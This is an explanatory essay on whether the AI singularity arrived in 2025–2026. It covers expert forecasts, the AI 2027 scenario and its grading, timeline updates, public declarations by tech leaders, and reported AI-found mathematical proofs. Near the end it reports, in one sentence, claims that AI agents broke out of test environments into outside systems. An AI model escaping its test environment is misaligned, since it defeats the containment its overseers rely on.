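When Musk presented xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, he said the world was at the start of an "intelligence Big Bang", according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"* (2025). The article contrasts this with Altman's expectation that AGI would arrive within about five years and have surprisingly little effect on society.

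### What other forecasters expected

Surveys at the time gave later dates. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. At the start of 2025, the middle estimate for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can enter a prediction, was around 2030.

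Even a group that expected rapid progress was more cautious than Musk. At about the same time, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters, most of whom had some experience in AI. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines that could beat human workers at every task by 2030, and 90 percent by 2040. This milestone was demanding and appeared to include robotics, so some of them may have expected the event Musk predicted to come sooner.

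A forecast means little without the exact question, because wording can change the answers by decades. The date for a 50 percent chance was 2047 when Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every *task*, and 2116 when they asked about every *occupation*.

Headlines about an imminent singularity often didn't say what forecasters had been asked to predict. Several drew on a compilation by the consultancy AIMultiple, which pooled more than 8,000 predictions by researchers, entrepreneurs and others. The predictions concerned different events, including AGI, machines that outperform workers, and the singularity. Live Science cited what appears to be the same compilation for a far less dramatic claim, that some people see about a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a few decades.

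Combining predictions about different events can be misleading. Amodei gave 2026 as the earliest year for AGI, and Kurzweil gave 2029 for AGI and about 2045 for people merging with AI. The researchers' two dates were 2047 and 2116. The median of these five dates is 2045, but it isn't an estimate of anything, because the dates refer to at least four different events. A headline writer could also combine the earliest date with the most dramatic word and announce that experts expect the singularity in 2026, which none of these people predicted.

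### What AI did in 2025

OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in late 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download. By the end of the year, every leading developer had reasoning models.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Some students also solved the sixth. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. A year earlier, Google's systems had scored 28 points, and people had to translate the problems into a formal language for them.

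GPT-5 came out in August and disappointed many people. Some users missed the friendlier manner of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT and restored for paying customers within days. On launch day, a fault in the software that chose between versions of the model also made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. GPT-5 still continued the rise in METR's time horizon, but OpenAI had released so many models since GPT-4 that users saw the progress in small steps.

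Agents had mixed success. ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and book a trip, struggled to find many regular users after its release in July. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did much better. By early September it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown tenfold in three months, according to figures quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

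Then, within a week in November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Programmers could now hand over larger jobs and check the results afterwards. The acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic began around then, though AI was probably not yet its main cause. Altman's forecast about agents joining the workforce was therefore right about programming, but the randomised trial from earlier in the year is a reason for caution about how much agents changed companies' output in 2025.

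### How well forecasters did

The AI Digest survey is a good test because people gave numbers in advance. The next table compares the median forecast for the end of 2025 with the result Epoch AI reported.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
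| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the rises are smaller than they look because OpenAI announced results for o3 around the time of the survey, which raised the starting points to 24 percent on FrontierMath and 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasters still did well on most benchmarks. Their largest error was on Cybench, partly because some of them expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest a dangerous ability.

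Forecasters were much less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three and underestimated revenue by almost half. Old data explains part of the revenue error, since the starting figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024 and should have been closer to $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue only to double or triple in a year. Even tripling $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

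Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them later, so the 2025 results don't show which group is right about 2030. Two people can agree on next year's mathematics score but disagree about whether a machine with that score is close to replacing a mathematician.

The annual State of AI Report has a longer record, with 69 of its own forecasts graded from 2018 to 2025: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial hits count as half. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the forecasts were, since a forecaster who makes only safe predictions can easily score higher.

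### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed scenario of an intelligence explosion. It came from the AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. His co-writers included Eli Lifland, who had one of the best records on the forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. Kokotajlo had written a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) described that forecast as close to a garbled but reasonable history of the years that followed.

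*AI 2027* did not predict a singularity in 2025. In its scenario, that year's AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use, while coding agents begin to change programming with little public attention. The intelligence explosion comes in 2027, when AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but by publication his median estimate had moved to 2028.

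In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, it estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario, with a score of 1 meaning the same pace. Overall, progress on these was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

- **Coding benchmark.** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13.
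- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's leading company reached that value.
- **Research speed-up.** AI helped research less than the scenario assumed, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was helping at the start of 2025.

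The 65 percent depends on how the forecasters combined the results. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned compute, which grew mostly as expected. The forecasters averaged within categories first so that compute wouldn't dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75 percent. The time-horizon grade also had two versions. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error.

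They graded themselves, which is a weakness, but they published the spreadsheet behind the grades. Some descriptive predictions were hard for anyone to grade. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead, and the grading put the real lead at zero to two months. One reader pointed out that the grading did not say which company was ahead.

The scenario's explosion starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, or roughly late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff.

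### Longer timelines, then shorter ones

The same team's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the team assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. By April 2026 the team was moving its estimates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited faster growth in the time horizon METR measures and the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6.

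The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

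| Forecast made | What AI would replace | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A company's programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | A company's programmers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | A company's researchers | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | A company's researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

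They estimated the arrival date in several ways. Extending recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running their full model many times and keeping only the runs that matched METR's finding. Such runs were rare, so the date relies on parts of the model that its makers had considered unlikely. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model and reached no strong conclusion.

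The methods also provide less independent support than it may seem, because several start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's records, and the public can't see much of the evidence behind them. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 percent. He agreed that the dates should move closer but thought some people were overreacting, and asked why they had needed METR before they believed what the companies were already saying.

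Measured by time horizon, AI was still well behind the scenario. A version of the team's original model that matched the pace of *AI 2027* predicted an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's longest 50 percent horizon in November was 27 hours. If the 80 percent horizon was still about a quarter as long, it was around seven hours, four doublings short of the prediction. Someone could therefore argue that AI was more than a year behind the scenario, based on the time horizon, or five months ahead of it, based on the speed-up at Anthropic.

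### The declarations of 2026

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's annual developer conference in May 2026 by saying that people were "at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated whether to include the line (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, 2026). His reasons were that agents had started to work, AI could now code properly, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. One of Google's products had built a computer operating system on its own for less than $1,000.

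At the same event, Hassabis said that AGI was still a very few years away and would come through gradual improvement rather than on a single day, according to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis* (2026). He also proposed an "Einstein test", in which developers would train a model on nothing written after 1901, then see whether it could make the discoveries that Einstein published in 1905, such as special relativity.

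Altman was more direct, saying on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) dates the remark to 25 July. In *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era*, Mullick (2026) interprets it as a claim about a feedback loop, in which AI tools write software and do research that improves the next AI tools. This interpretation fits Altman's essay from the year before.

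Musk had been saying much the same since January, when he also said at Davos that AI smarter than any human was still to come. He evidently didn't think the singularity required such an AI. In late July he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and repeated that the singularity was here, as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Amodei preferred the term "the AI exponential".

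Axios also reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company that would automate machine-learning research, and that investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into another company with a similar aim. These decisions show that the people involved believe a feedback loop is possible, and some of them stand to lose a great deal if they are wrong. But the decisions are weak evidence that the loop is already running. Axios noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers.

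Musk and others also cited incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside systems. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that the incidents showed poor security rather than superintelligence.

### The mathematical results

The evidence from mathematics was stronger. In the week after Altman's podcast appearance, OpenAI briefed officials in Washington on its Astra model, according to Axios. The company said Astra had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Two later results were much more famous.

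On 26 October, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list is met. Checking every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each added variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods had reduced the growth per variable, but according to the hypothesis, no method could avoid exponential growth altogether. OpenAI's AI found a method that avoids it, and a computer checked the proof.

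The new method doesn't make every such puzzle easy. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a puzzle with n variables took 2^√n steps. With 10,000 variables, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, vastly fewer but still far too many for any computer. So the related question of whether P equals NP remains open. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input.

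A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers, outside a simple known set, lie on a particular line. This means that the primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be. The original proof had 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026).

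Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the surprise was that anyone had proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was surprising because it turned out to be false after researchers had assumed it in their work for decades. Vinge thought a singularity would make the future hard to foresee, and an AI overturning a standard assumption of computer science is at least a small example of that.

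Both results confirm Altman's forecast of new insights in 2026, and they show that AI can exceed the best people at some of the hardest intellectual work. But people had posed both problems long before, and a computer could check the answers. Hassabis's Einstein test would require a system to find the right question as well as the answer. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is even broader, because it covers every intellectual activity. A proof about prime numbers also doesn't show that AI is improving AI, although the skills that produced it may help with that.

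Musk drew a stronger conclusion. On 22 November, he replied to the commentator Liv Boeree's joke about the Riemann hypothesis by writing that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcoming readers to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post did not say which model he meant or offer specific evidence.

### What the speakers meant

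Marcus complained in July that none of the people announcing the singularity had defined it. He checked several definitions and found that AI met none of them. People could still switch the systems off, nobody had merged with a machine, and forecasters could still predict some way ahead. He thought superintelligence would probably not arrive this decade, but described Hassabis's "foothills" as the safer claim.

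Marcus wrote before the autumn's mathematical results, but they don't answer his complaint about definitions. He was slightly unfair to Hassabis, who had told Semafor that he used "singularity" for "the era that we're in". That is a definition of sorts, but a very convenient one, because it means nobody could deny that the singularity has begun. The next table shows what "singularity" would have to mean for each speaker's claim to be true.

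| Claim | Sense of "singularity" it needs |
|---|---|
| Hassabis, May: the foothills | A period of accelerating change that leads up to AGI |
| Altman, July: we are in it | An early form of Good's feedback loop, with people still doing part of the work |
| Musk, July: AI is superhuman at many things | The loose sense of rapid, unpredictable change, because Vinge and Good both required more than superiority at *many* things |
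| Musk, November: superintelligence is here | Vinge's event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence |

Crowcroft accepted part of what Altman's case depends on when he told Live Science that a point at which AI improves mainly through its own work was "certainly a thing slowly arriving". He added that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that computer scientists have long used software to improve software. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats AI-written code as proof of a singularity. It would be weaker if AI also took over deciding what to build, because no compiler has done that.

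That summer, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. A few weeks later he said AGI had arrived. The two statements are consistent if AGI means matching human abilities and the singularity means what might follow.

Yann LeCun replied to Musk's November post within hours. He pointed out that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that robots could not match what an eight-year-old does without training. This is a strong objection if superintelligence must include physical skills, but Good wrote only of *intellectual* activities. To show that Musk was wrong in Good's sense, LeCun would need examples from desk work, such as the poor research designs that METR got from models in the same month.

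Anil Seth argues against trusting the feeling that AI has reached a turning point. He told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat. Someone in 2016 or 2036 could have the same impression, so it doesn't show that 2026 is special. This is a good argument against Musk's and Altman's sense of living at a unique moment, but a weaker one against METR's finding at Anthropic, because a doubling in the *rate* of progress would depart from the old exponential curve.

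Seth concluded that people could identify a singularity only in hindsight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point with the black-hole comparison that Vinge and Altman had used. In remarks quoted by The Week, he said that someone falling into a large black hole crosses its event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet "everything still seems the same as before".

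If he is right, the fact that daily life looked ordinary in 2025 and 2026 is poor evidence that nothing irreversible has happened. It is also no evidence that something has, because life would look just as ordinary far outside the horizon. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass and spin, but nobody has a similar formula for AI.
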